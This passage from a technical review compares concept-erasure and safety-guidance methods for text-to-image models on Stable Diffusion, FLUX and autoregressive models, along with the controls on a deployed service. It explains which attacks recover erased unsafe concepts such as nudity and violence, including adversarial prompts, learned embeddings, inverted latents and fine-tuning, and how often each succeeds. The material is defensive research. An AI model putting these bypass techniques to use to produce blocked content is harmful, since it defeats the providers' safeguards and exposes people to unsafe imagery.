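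AEGIS was also less effective on FLUX.1-dev, where it reduced the success rate of visual synonyms from 85% to 40% for nudity and from 58% to 26% for violence.

### What a tester needs to recover an erased concept

Researchers have tested erased models with many inputs besides prompts. Some of these tests need only a text box, while others require the model's weights or control of the sampling program.

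| Test | What the tester supplies | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt | Text | Any user of a hosted service |
| Learned embedding | A text vector trained on pictures of the concept | A user who can load custom vectors |
| Image completion | Part of a picture, or an unfinished latent | A user of some editing tools, or someone who runs the model |
| Chosen starting noise | A latent calculated from a picture | Someone who controls the sampling program |
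| Extra noise during sampling | A change to the denoising steps | Someone who controls the sampling program |
| Further training | New training steps | Someone with the weights |

Only adversarial prompts directly test whether a user's prompt can override safety conditioning. Finding one may require access to the model's weights, but anyone can then type it into a hosted service. The other tests mainly show whether the model can still produce the erased concept, which matters more when a company releases the model's weights.

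### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

A model that responds to "dog" with a picture of something else may have lost the ability to draw dogs ("destruction-based removal"), or it may only steer away from them when it receives the word ("guidance-based avoidance"). *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms and tests seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles.

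Two of the methods are meant to make the model less likely to generate the concept, whatever the prompt. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the noise in images of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to generate the concept more often, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. A third method, STEREO, searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model to resist them.

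Lu and colleagues used four kinds of probe:

- They searched for inputs that restore the concept, using UnlearnDiffAtk for prompts and textual inversion for learned embeddings.
- They supplied visual context, either a picture with a part missing or an unfinished image from the original model.
- They added extra noise during denoising, so that generation could reach a wider range of images.
- They tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as erasure progressed.

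The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead gives the percentage in which it recognised unrelated concepts. For the unfinished images, the original model had completed 10 of the 50 steps.

| Method | Plain prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned embedding | Unfinished image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
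| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The methods differ little on plain prompts but clearly on the other probes. UCE and both versions of ESD avoid the concept rather than destroy it, and it returned under every probe. RECE also seems to avoid it, since it resisted adversarial prompts but not learned embeddings. Gradient ascent is the clearest case of destruction. Task Vector and STEREO are closer to destruction, with exceptions. Task Vector could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. When STEREO finished images begun by the original model, its result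 rose from 3.2% if the original model had run five steps to 21.2% if it had run ten.

The replacement images fit this division. As gradient ascent and Task Vector grew stronger, they tended to replace each concept with one particular alternative. ESD produced more varied images, similar to those from an empty prompt, which makes sense because its training target doesn't specify a replacement.

Some of the probes overstate what the erased model can do by itself. When the original model runs ten steps before the erased model takes over, much of the concept may already be in the image. The extra-noise figures come from the best match among several attempts. Lu and colleagues also argue mathematically that added noise can recover an erased concept, but they prove only that the probability is above zero, so recovery could still be extremely rare.

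Even an ordinary choice of sampler may matter. With two standard samplers that add random noise, the concept appeared in about 13% of ESD-u's images and 20% of ESD-x's, compared with 1.0% and 3.6% in the plain-prompt test. If these figures also come from the best of several attempts, the real difference is smaller. A provider should still test an erased model with the sampler it intends to use.

For a hosted service, the adversarial-prompt column matters most, and the distinction between avoidance and destruction is less useful there. Models erased with RECE produced the concept about as rarely as those erased with gradient ascent, and RECE did much less damage to unrelated concepts. This result may not hold elsewhere. Lu and colleagues didn't test nudity or violence, and in Yin and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE 54% of the time for churches and 65% for nudity.

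### Text, learned embeddings and inverted latents

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of input on ESD, UCE and Receler. They erased everyday categories such as airplanes, dogs and trucks, then used an object detector to measure the percentage of images that still showed the erased category.

| Input | Model used to prepare it | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
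| Plain prompt | None | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | Not the erased model | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | Original | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding | Erased | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Original | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Erased | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Adversarial prompts greatly weakened ESD and UCE but had no effect on Receler, whose training includes such prompts. Receler also resisted embeddings learned on the original model, but it failed more than half the time when Weng and colleagues learned them on the erased model. Small random changes to the reference pictures made embeddings from the original model more effective against ESD and UCE, raising their failure rates to 74.0% and 54.2%, but hardly changed Receler's failure rate.

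An inverted latent is starting noise calculated by running the denoising process backwards from an existing picture. Generating images from inverted latents defeated all three erasure methods, including Receler, and generally worked best with an empty prompt. Naming the erased concept in the prompt made the concept appear less often. One would expect this from erasure that depends on words, since an empty prompt has no words for the edited connections to act on. *VisualErase* addresses this weakness more directly by also training on the empty prompt.

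The inverted-latent results matter less for a service that accepts only text than for one that also edits uploaded images, because the user must supply a picture of the concept, which the model mostly reproduces. Weng and colleagues propose a safeguard for image-editing services that finds the parts of the latent linked to the erased concept and replaces them with fresh noise partway through generation. With latents prepared on the erased model and an empty prompt, the safeguard reduced ESD's figure from 92.9% to 35.1% and Receler's from 94.4% to 42.2%.

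### Starting noise and further training

The chance that ordinary use would produce an image of an erased concept depends on how unusual the required starting noise is. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues examined this for nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn, in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). They took pictures of erased concepts, calculated starting noise for each, and ran the erased models from that noise. Models erased with each of the nine methods reproduced the pictures with high fidelity.

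They then measured how likely the starting noise was compared with noise calculated from ordinary photographs:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,N)}$$

$E$, $R$ and $N$ are the distributions of likelihood scores for noise from pictures of the erased concept, noise from ordinary photographs and true random noise, respectively. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far apart two distributions are. A ratio of 1 means the noise from pictures of the erased concept is no more unusual than the noise from ordinary photographs. Effective erasure should give a high ratio. The highest was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and many methods scored about the same as the model with no erasure. Rusanovsky and colleagues also found many different starting points for the same picture, and suggest that complete erasure may be intractable.

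This is good evidence that the erased models can still represent the pictures, but weaker evidence that they would produce them by chance. A starting latent can have an ordinary likelihood score and still almost never occur, because there are so many possible latents. A user who changes the random seed gets another random latent, which is very unlikely to be the chosen one. AdvUnlearn's result is unsurprising because the method leaves the denoiser unchanged.

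Further training is a more practical way to undo erasure for someone with the weights. *Erased or Dormant?* tested two forms of it on ten kinds of object. One reversed ESD's training objective, and the other, DreamBooth, teaches a model a new subject from example pictures. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.88% of the original model's images and in 0.48% after ESD. Reversed ESD raised this to 76.68%, and DreamBooth raised it to 46.98%. For UCE, the average rose from 11.24% to 48.80% with reversed ESD and to 58.25% with DreamBooth. In a timing test on one object, each method took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

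The paper concludes that the erased concepts were still in the models. The speed of recovery supports this, but DreamBooth trains on pictures of the concept, so it may partly reteach it. The reversed ESD method may do so too, because its formula appears to take the training target from the original model. It would help to compare how quickly the same training teaches a model a concept it was never trained on. The explanation hardly matters to a company deciding whether to release its weights, since the concept returns within minutes either way. Users of a hosted service can't run either kind of training.

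### The reply from adversarially trained erasure

Yin and colleagues' method, S-GRACE, trains the text encoder against attacks, as AdvUnlearn does. It first searches for text vectors that still bring back the concept, with an added term that keeps them close in meaning to the concept's name. It then trains the encoder to move these vectors away from the concept and towards something related, while keeping its encodings of a set of other prompts unchanged. The process takes about four minutes, compared with about 22 hours for AdvUnlearn.

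The next table shows their results for nudity, with attack success in percent and image quality on COCO captions. CPE is another erasure method that trains against attacks.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 75.0 | 26.1 | 80.0 | 30.12 | 14.36 |
| RECE | 15.5 | 64.8 | 13.4 | 65.5 | 30.95 | 14.45 |
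| Receler | 26.8 | 31.2 | 1.1 | 42.3 | 31.02 | 14.10 |
| CPE | 3.5 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 31.19 | 13.89 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 29.6 | 7.8 | 31.0 | 30.23 | 15.70 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 29.30 | 15.04 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 29.44 | 15.01 |

Adversarial training makes attacks much less likely to succeed. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded about a sixth as often against S-GRACE as against ESD. But no method stopped every attack, not even AdvUnlearn, which had blocked every fixed prompt in Jain and colleagues' nudity tests.

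The true success rate of attacks on AdvUnlearn is uncertain. Li and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 64.79% of the time, three times the figure in the table. They describe concept erasure as a change to the denoiser, so they may have applied AdvUnlearn's training there instead of to the text encoder. Their method replaces ESD's single-word target with one nearer the centre of the related meanings. Adding this target reduced the attack's success rate from 76.05% to 26.06% for ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn. They report that it had little effect on unrelated content.

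The two strongest methods in the table, S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn, also had the lowest CLIP scores, about two points below the original model. Greater resistance to attacks doesn't always come with a matching drop in CLIP score, since CPE resisted attacks better than ESD and kept nearly all of the original score. Testing on COCO captions also may not reveal damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO lost only about one point of CLIP score in the table, but in Lu and colleagues' test the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in just 52.8% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

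Tests of S-GRACE also show that a model can score well on safety even when it produces much worse images. When Yin and colleagues removed the part of the training that protects other prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to zero, but FID rose from 15.01 to 87.27. They acknowledge that the complete method is still vulnerable to an attack that uses learned embeddings, which a text-only service wouldn't accept.

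Adversarial training can make a narrow concept very hard to recover by prompt, but prompts can still often bring back a broad one. For Van Gogh's style, no attack succeeded against S-GRACE, and for four kinds of object the success rate never exceeded 4%. UnlearnDiffAtk, however, succeeded 37.6% of the time for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity. Yin and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the more complex meaning of these categories.

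## Combined safeguards, newer models and deployed services

If an erased model still produces unsafe images for some prompts, a provider could add safety conditioning. Shin and colleagues tried this with DUO, the erasure method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images, and found that the conditioning often added little.

### Guidance on top of an erased model

One experiment used DUO to make four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The versions differ in β, a setting that keeps the erased model close to the original, so a low β erases more but also changes the model more. The experiment added either SLD at its medium level or SAFREE to each version, then tested nudity on 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and violence on 150 I2P prompts.

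The table gives the defence success rate, the percentage of prompts for which the detector found nothing unsafe. "Listed words" means SLD or SAFREE used ordinary phrases for the unwanted content. "Recovered vector" means the researchers replaced those phrases with a vector of their own.

| Concept | β | DUO alone | SLD, listed words | SLD, recovered vector | SAFREE, listed words | SAFREE, recovered vector |
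|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 99.0 |
| Nudity | 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 84.2 | 96.8 |
| Nudity | 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 99.0 | 68.4 | 95.8 |
| Nudity | 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 56.8 | 94.7 |
| Violence | 250 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 |
| Violence | 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 93.3 |
| Violence | 1,000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 94.7 |
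| Violence | 2,000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 57.3 | 83.3 |

For nudity at β = 1,000, SLD with listed words made no difference. SAFREE lowered the success rate from 71.6% to 68.4%, a difference of only three prompts that could easily be due to chance.

The guidance equations may explain why this happens. SLD steers away from the unsafe text by subtracting a multiple of $\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing$, the difference between the predictions for that text and for the empty prompt. Erasure is meant to remove the effect of the same words. If it succeeds completely, "nudity" has the same effect as no text, so the difference is zero and SLD subtracts nothing, whatever the safety scale. An adversarial prompt that evokes the concept in other words can still work, because its prediction still differs from the one for the empty prompt.

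Erasure with ESD could in theory make SLD harmful. A model that matched ESD's target exactly would give

$$\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing=-\eta\,(\epsilon_n^{0}-\epsilon_\varnothing^{0})$$

where the superscript 0 marks the original model's predictions. SLD would subtract this negative quantity and so push the image towards nudity. Shin and colleagues didn't test ESD, and real training only approximates the target.

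SAFREE has a related problem when used with an erased model. It removes the part of a prompt that points towards its listed phrases, but the model may already ignore that part and respond to something else.

Shin and colleagues' solution is to find a text vector that the erased model still responds to and use it in place of the listed words. They generated unsafe pictures with the original model, 77 for nudity and 150 for violence. They then kept the erased model frozen and adjusted a vector $c$ until it helped the model predict the noise in those pictures:

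$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\rVert^2$$

Attackers use the same technique to bring back an erased concept, which takes about 15 minutes per model. For nudity at β = 1,000, the recovered vector raised the success rate to 99.0% with SLD and 95.8% with SAFREE. A vector recovered from the β = 500 model also worked on the other three models, with success rates of at least 90.5%.

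### How general the conflict is

Shin and colleagues conclude that there is a "fundamental incompatibility" between the two kinds of safeguard, but their violence results suggest that the incompatibility is a matter of degree. At β = 2,000, SLD with listed words raised the success rate from 18.7% to 58.0%. The increase shrank to 14.7 percentage points at β = 1,000 and 2.0 at β = 500, and at β = 250 SLD lowered the rate by 4.7 points. SAFREE followed the same pattern. This is what one would expect if erasure gradually weakens the model's response to the words that guidance relies on, because a lightly erased model still responds to them.

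A provider could get some of that gain by lowering DUO's β, which erases more. Shin and colleagues measured how similar the images were to the original model's, with 1 meaning identical. At β = 2,000 with SLD, the success rate was 58.0% and the similarity 0.832. DUO alone at β = 1,000 did about as well, with 61.3% and 0.820. Adding SLD helped more at β = 1,000, where the success rate was 76.0% and the similarity 0.784. DUO alone needed a β of 500 to reach 75.3%, which reduced the similarity to 0.632.

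The nudity results fit this pattern less well. SLD added only 4.2 points even at β = 2,000, but erasure may not be the reason. In Jain and colleagues' figures, SLD at its medium level gave no protection against these prompts on the unerased model. The recovered vector might also improve SLD on an unerased model, since a vector learned from unsafe pictures could represent them better than a list of words. Testing the vector on the unerased model would help separate these explanations, but Shin and colleagues don't report doing so.

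The recovered vector also changed the images more than the listed words did. On nudity at β = 1,000, similarity was 0.771 with DUO alone. Replacing the listed words with the vector lowered similarity from 0.744 to 0.630 in SLD and from 0.666 to 0.591 in SAFREE. Some loss is unavoidable, because the comparison seems to use the same unsafe prompts and a safe picture can't closely match an unsafe one. The study has no separate measure for harmless prompts, so the effect on ordinary users is unclear.

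### A safety token on a model trained on filtered data

PromptSafe worked better with Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose makers had filtered its training data. Jing and colleagues measured an unsafe ratio for sexual content of 48.76% on version 2.1 and 72.64% on version 1.4. Filtering didn't help with political content, which had a slightly higher ratio on the newer model (36.32% against 32.84%). When Jing and colleagues trained new tokens for the filtered models, PromptSafe reduced the unsafe ratios further, to low levels in all four categories.

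Two differences from the DUO experiment may explain this. The filtered model still responded to unsafe words, since it produced sexual content for nearly half of the sexual prompts. Each token was also trained on the model it would protect, whereas SLD and SAFREE started with a fixed list of phrases.

The same token might be harder to train on a strongly erased model. PromptSafe trains its token on the difference between the model's predictions for an unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite, and erasure could make those predictions nearly equal. Training might then require adversarial prompts that can still produce the erased content. Neither Jing and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested a token on a concept-erased model.

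### Moving a safety token to another model

A safety token can work on a closely related model without retraining. Yuan and colleagues added PromptGuard's vectors, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, to version 1.5. The average unsafe ratio fell from 39.13% to 5.53%, slightly lower than the 5.84% they measured on version 1.4. For sexual content, the ratio fell from 71.67% to 0.83%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this result to the shared text encoder. This is plausible, but the two models also have similar denoisers, since both were fine-tuned from version 1.2. The result therefore doesn't show that a token would work with every denoiser that uses the same encoder.

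Tokens transfer less reliably to a different encoder. Jing and colleagues applied tokens trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 2 and SDXL, whose encoders use vectors of different sizes. The tokens became less effective, though they still reduced violent and political content. On SDXL, they lowered the unsafe ratio for sexual content by more than 18%.

Training a new token for the new model doesn't fully solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues trained PromptGuard against sexual content on SDXL and on DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5 instead of CLIP as its text encoder. The table gives the unsafe ratio (%) at each training weight λ, alongside the earlier results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

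| λ | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 71.17 | 51.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.1 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.3 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.6 | 9.0 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 42.5 | 39.0 |

At its best setting, the token removed a little over half of the unsafe images on each newer model, compared with 95% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Raising λ above that setting weakened the protection. On SDXL, the unsafe ratio rose from 23.5% at λ = 0.4 to 42.5% at λ = 0.7. The value of 0.7 had worked best on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a provider that reused it on a newer model would lose most of the protection.

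It isn't clear why the best value changed. When λ is above 0.5, the unlimited push away from the unsafe image dominates training, and on the newer models it may change the token so much that it no longer has much effect on nudity. CLIP scores would help show whether these tokens had little effect on any image or damaged images in other ways, but Yuan and colleagues report only unsafe ratios for the two models. They also report only one training run per setting, though chance is a less likely explanation because both curves rise at high λ.

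### What changes with T5 or a language model

CLIP's causal mask prevents a token at the end of a prompt from changing the vectors of the user's words. T5's encoder has no such mask, so a safety token can change those vectors from either end of the prompt. The user's words can also change the safety token's vector, even when that token comes first.

T5 was also trained on text alone. Its training never matched pictures with a single end-of-text vector, so there is less reason to expect that vector to hold most of a prompt's meaning. A token at the end might gain access to the user's words but lose its most effective target. The DeepFloyd IF results show no clear benefit from the change, although that model also differs from Stable Diffusion in other ways, such as denoising pixels instead of a latent and doing so in three stages.

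Language models such as LLaMA do have a causal mask, but they may store a prompt's meaning differently from CLIP. *Padding Tone* examined LLaMA-UNet, which uses a language model fine-tuned to serve as its text encoder. Images generated from the padding alone matched their prompts better than images generated from the prompt's own tokens. Most of the useful information was in the early padding. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. A safety token added at the end of the user's words would come just before this padding and could influence all of it.

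The denoiser's design also matters. In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, cross-attention uses the text vectors without changing them. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention lets text and image vectors update one another throughout denoising. *Padding Tone* found that FLUX can store information in the padding during this process, even though the padding carries almost none when it leaves the text encoder.

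Under joint attention, a safety vector added after the text encoder could still change the vectors of the user's words, which it can't do under cross-attention. The user's words could also change the safety vector in successive layers, so neither gets lasting protection from its position. The published tests of PromptGuard and PromptSafe don't include a joint-attention model, so it's hard to say whether joint attention would help the safety vector or the user's prompt more.

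### Guidance and erasure on FLUX

Negative guidance has transferred well to FLUX.1-dev. Jain and colleagues tested TraSCE on it, using the same attack sets as for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success in percent, with a range across Ring-A-Bell's three prompt lengths.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
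| None | 82.1–83.2 | 11.8 | 49.0 | 23.9 | 20.41 | 0.309 |
| TraSCE | 3.2–9.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 21.41 | 0.309 |

TraSCE, which anchors guidance at the empty prompt, blocked most attacks with little loss of image quality. But some of the attacks were much weaker on the newer model, FLUX, even without a safeguard. MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded 95.7% of the time on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 11.8% of the time on unprotected FLUX, probably because they were made for older models. Their low success rate against a safeguard on FLUX is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle prompts written for FLUX. The Ring-A-Bell result is more informative, since those prompts still worked well without a safeguard.

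FLUX is a flow-matching model. It predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a latent should move between noise and image, rather than the noise in the latent. Guidance can combine velocities in the same way as noise predictions, and *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a safeguard called DVE. (This team is separate from the ones behind AdvUnlearn and DiSCO.) Despite its name, DVE leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a form of safety conditioning.

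At each step, DVE predicts one velocity for the unwanted concept, $v_e$, and one for a safe alternative called an anchor, $v_a$. It then measures how far the velocity for the user's prompt, $v$, points from the concept towards the anchor:

$$d=\frac{v_a-v_e}{\lVert v_a-v_e\rVert},\qquad q=\langle v,d\rangle$$

A strongly negative $q$ means that the image is heading towards the unwanted concept. If $q$ is below a threshold $\tau$, DVE changes the velocity to

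$$v'=v+\gamma(\tau-q)\,d$$

Taking the product with $d$ again shows that the new value of $q$ is $q+\gamma(\tau-q)$. Zhang and colleagues used $\tau=-15$ and $\gamma=3$, so −20 becomes −5 and −40 becomes 35. The correction grows with the strength of the request, whereas anchored negative prompting subtracts a fixed amount that a stronger request can exceed. But the correction acts only along $d$, so a prompt that produces nudity in another way may never cross the threshold.

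The next table compares DVE with three methods that change the model's weights. EraseAnything was designed for flow-matching models, while the other two were developed for older diffusion models. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7–97.9 | 30.8 | 72.8 | 43.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 57.9–60.0 | 7.9 | 38.4 | 21.1 |
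| ESD | 56.8–64.2 | 15.4 | 47.7 | 26.8 |
| EraseAnything | 58.9–67.4 | 11.2 | 40.4 | 21.8 |
| DVE | 5.3–15.8 | 7.1 | 17.2 | 9.9 |

DVE did much better on every set except MMA-Diffusion, where Concept Ablation was close. This reverses the usual result on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where erasure generally resisted fixed nudity prompts better than conditioning. However, the comparison leaves out AdvUnlearn and other erasure methods that train against attacks, as well as UCE, which had been the best weight-changing method on I2P. FLUX produced 605 exposed body parts unprotected, 173 with UCE and 146 with DVE. But UCE damaged the images badly, raising FID from 21.32 to 30.71, while DVE raised it only to 21.70.

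The main drawback of DVE is that it slows generation, since it needs two more predictions per step. An image took 16.37 seconds instead of 5.45. Applying the correction in only the first 8 of 28 steps cut this to 8.56 seconds, but the number of exposed body parts rose from 146 to 212. On FLUX, correcting the early steps therefore provides much of the reduction in exposed body parts, but correcting later steps reduces them further.

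DVE and TraSCE were tested in different set-ups. Even unprotected FLUX had different attack success rates in the two papers, so the figures don't show which method is better.

### Models that build images from tokens

Autoregressive image models generate a picture as a long sequence of image tokens, predicting each one from the text and the image tokens before it, much as a chatbot predicts text. They don't remove noise, but guidance still works because they score every possible next token. The standard negative-prompt rule can use these scores instead of noise predictions, so guidance collapse should be possible here too.

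*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapted concept erasure to these models. As in ESD, a frozen copy of the original model supplies a target that points away from the concept, but the target consists of token scores instead of predicted noise.

A direct adaptation of ESD failed because the predictions with and without the concept came from two separate pictures. As the pictures diverged, their scores stopped being comparable, and training ruined the model before erasing anything. OBLIVIATE generates one unsafe picture and makes both predictions from the same partial image at every position. It trains the model to match the target's probabilities across the whole sequence, not just its most likely token.

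Shakibania and colleagues compared it with negative prompting and an adapted form of SLD on three models. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the unwanted content. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a set of unsafe prompts that people have checked.

| Model | Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | T2I-RiskyPrompt, nudity | T2I-RiskyPrompt, gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | None | 91.58 | 45.82 | 87.65 |
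| Liquid | Negative prompt | 35.79 | 17.67 | 66.19 |
| Liquid | SLD | 58.95 | 25.23 | 76.62 |
| Liquid | OBLIVIATE | 3.15 | 3.73 | 39.06 |
| Emu3-Gen | None | 82.10 | 45.91 | 86.94 |
| Emu3-Gen | Negative prompt | 24.21 | 10.30 | 62.25 |
| Emu3-Gen | SLD | 48.43 | 20.43 | 62.86 |
| Emu3-Gen | OBLIVIATE | 11.57 | 4.97 | 56.78 |
| Janus-Pro | None | 55.79 | 62.08 | 94.74 |
| Janus-Pro | Negative prompt | 18.95 | 18.47 | 90.89 |
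| Janus-Pro | SLD | 22.10 | 50.44 | 85.02 |
| Janus-Pro | OBLIVIATE | 1.05 | 18.11 | 77.83 |

Erasure outperformed the other methods in every test, but sometimes only slightly. On the T2I-RiskyPrompt nudity test with Janus-Pro, it performed almost the same as an ordinary negative prompt. Gore remained difficult for every method, as violence often does in diffusion models.

The wording used for erasure also mattered. On Emu3-Gen, a fuller description of explicit content reduced the average detection rate to 4.76%, compared with 27.78% for a simple one. For the Coca-Cola logo, the short name worked far better, with a detection rate of 4.14%, compared with 91.19% for a detailed description. Erasing several things at once was harder. On Janus-Pro, erasing one or two kinds of object removed them completely, but when five were erased, the model still drew them 47.56% of the time.

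Shakibania and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, so these figures don't show how well OBLIVIATE would resist an attacker who searched for prompts against the erased model. They also don't show that erasure works better than conditioning in autoregressive models in general. A new form of erasure beat older forms of conditioning on these three models, while on FLUX a new form of conditioning beat mostly older erasure methods. In both cases, the winning method was the one its authors had designed for that type of model.

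### Controls on a deployed service

OpenAI's image service has also moved from the diffusion-based DALL·E to 4o image generation, which OpenAI (2025) describes as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. A model inside a chatbot can in principle use the chatbot's system prompt, which would let the provider give it instructions separately from the user's prompt. Stable Diffusion has no such separate channel.

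The safeguards that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT Images 2.0, in a system card from April 2026, don't depend on the image model obeying such an instruction. There are three main layers:

- Text classifiers can block a request before generation begins.
- Image classifiers can block unsafe pictures that a user uploads.
- A final check examines the generated image before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a safety system built on the same foundations, with added safeguards for new risks. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists a later card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6, which covers safeguards and image provenance. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also adds invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata, a record of where an image came from. These help people identify an image afterwards but don't prevent anyone from making it.

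All three layers are outside the image model, so a prompt that overrides a safety token or negative prompt would still have to get past them. Stable Diffusion's own image checker missed about 29% of the unsafe images in Yuan and colleagues' test on MMA-Diffusion. If it missed the same share of those that got past PromptGuard, adding it as a final check would cut the token's 5.53% to roughly 1.6%. The real figure could be higher, because images that get past a token may be less explicit and harder for a checker to recognise.

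Safeguards outside the model offer little protection once a company releases the model's weights. Shakibania and colleagues cite FLUX.2 as a recent release that already uses concept erasure. A hosted service can keep its classifiers in place, but it may have to check billions of images. The Next Web reports OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images a week, so even one unsafe image in a million would mean about 3,000 a week.
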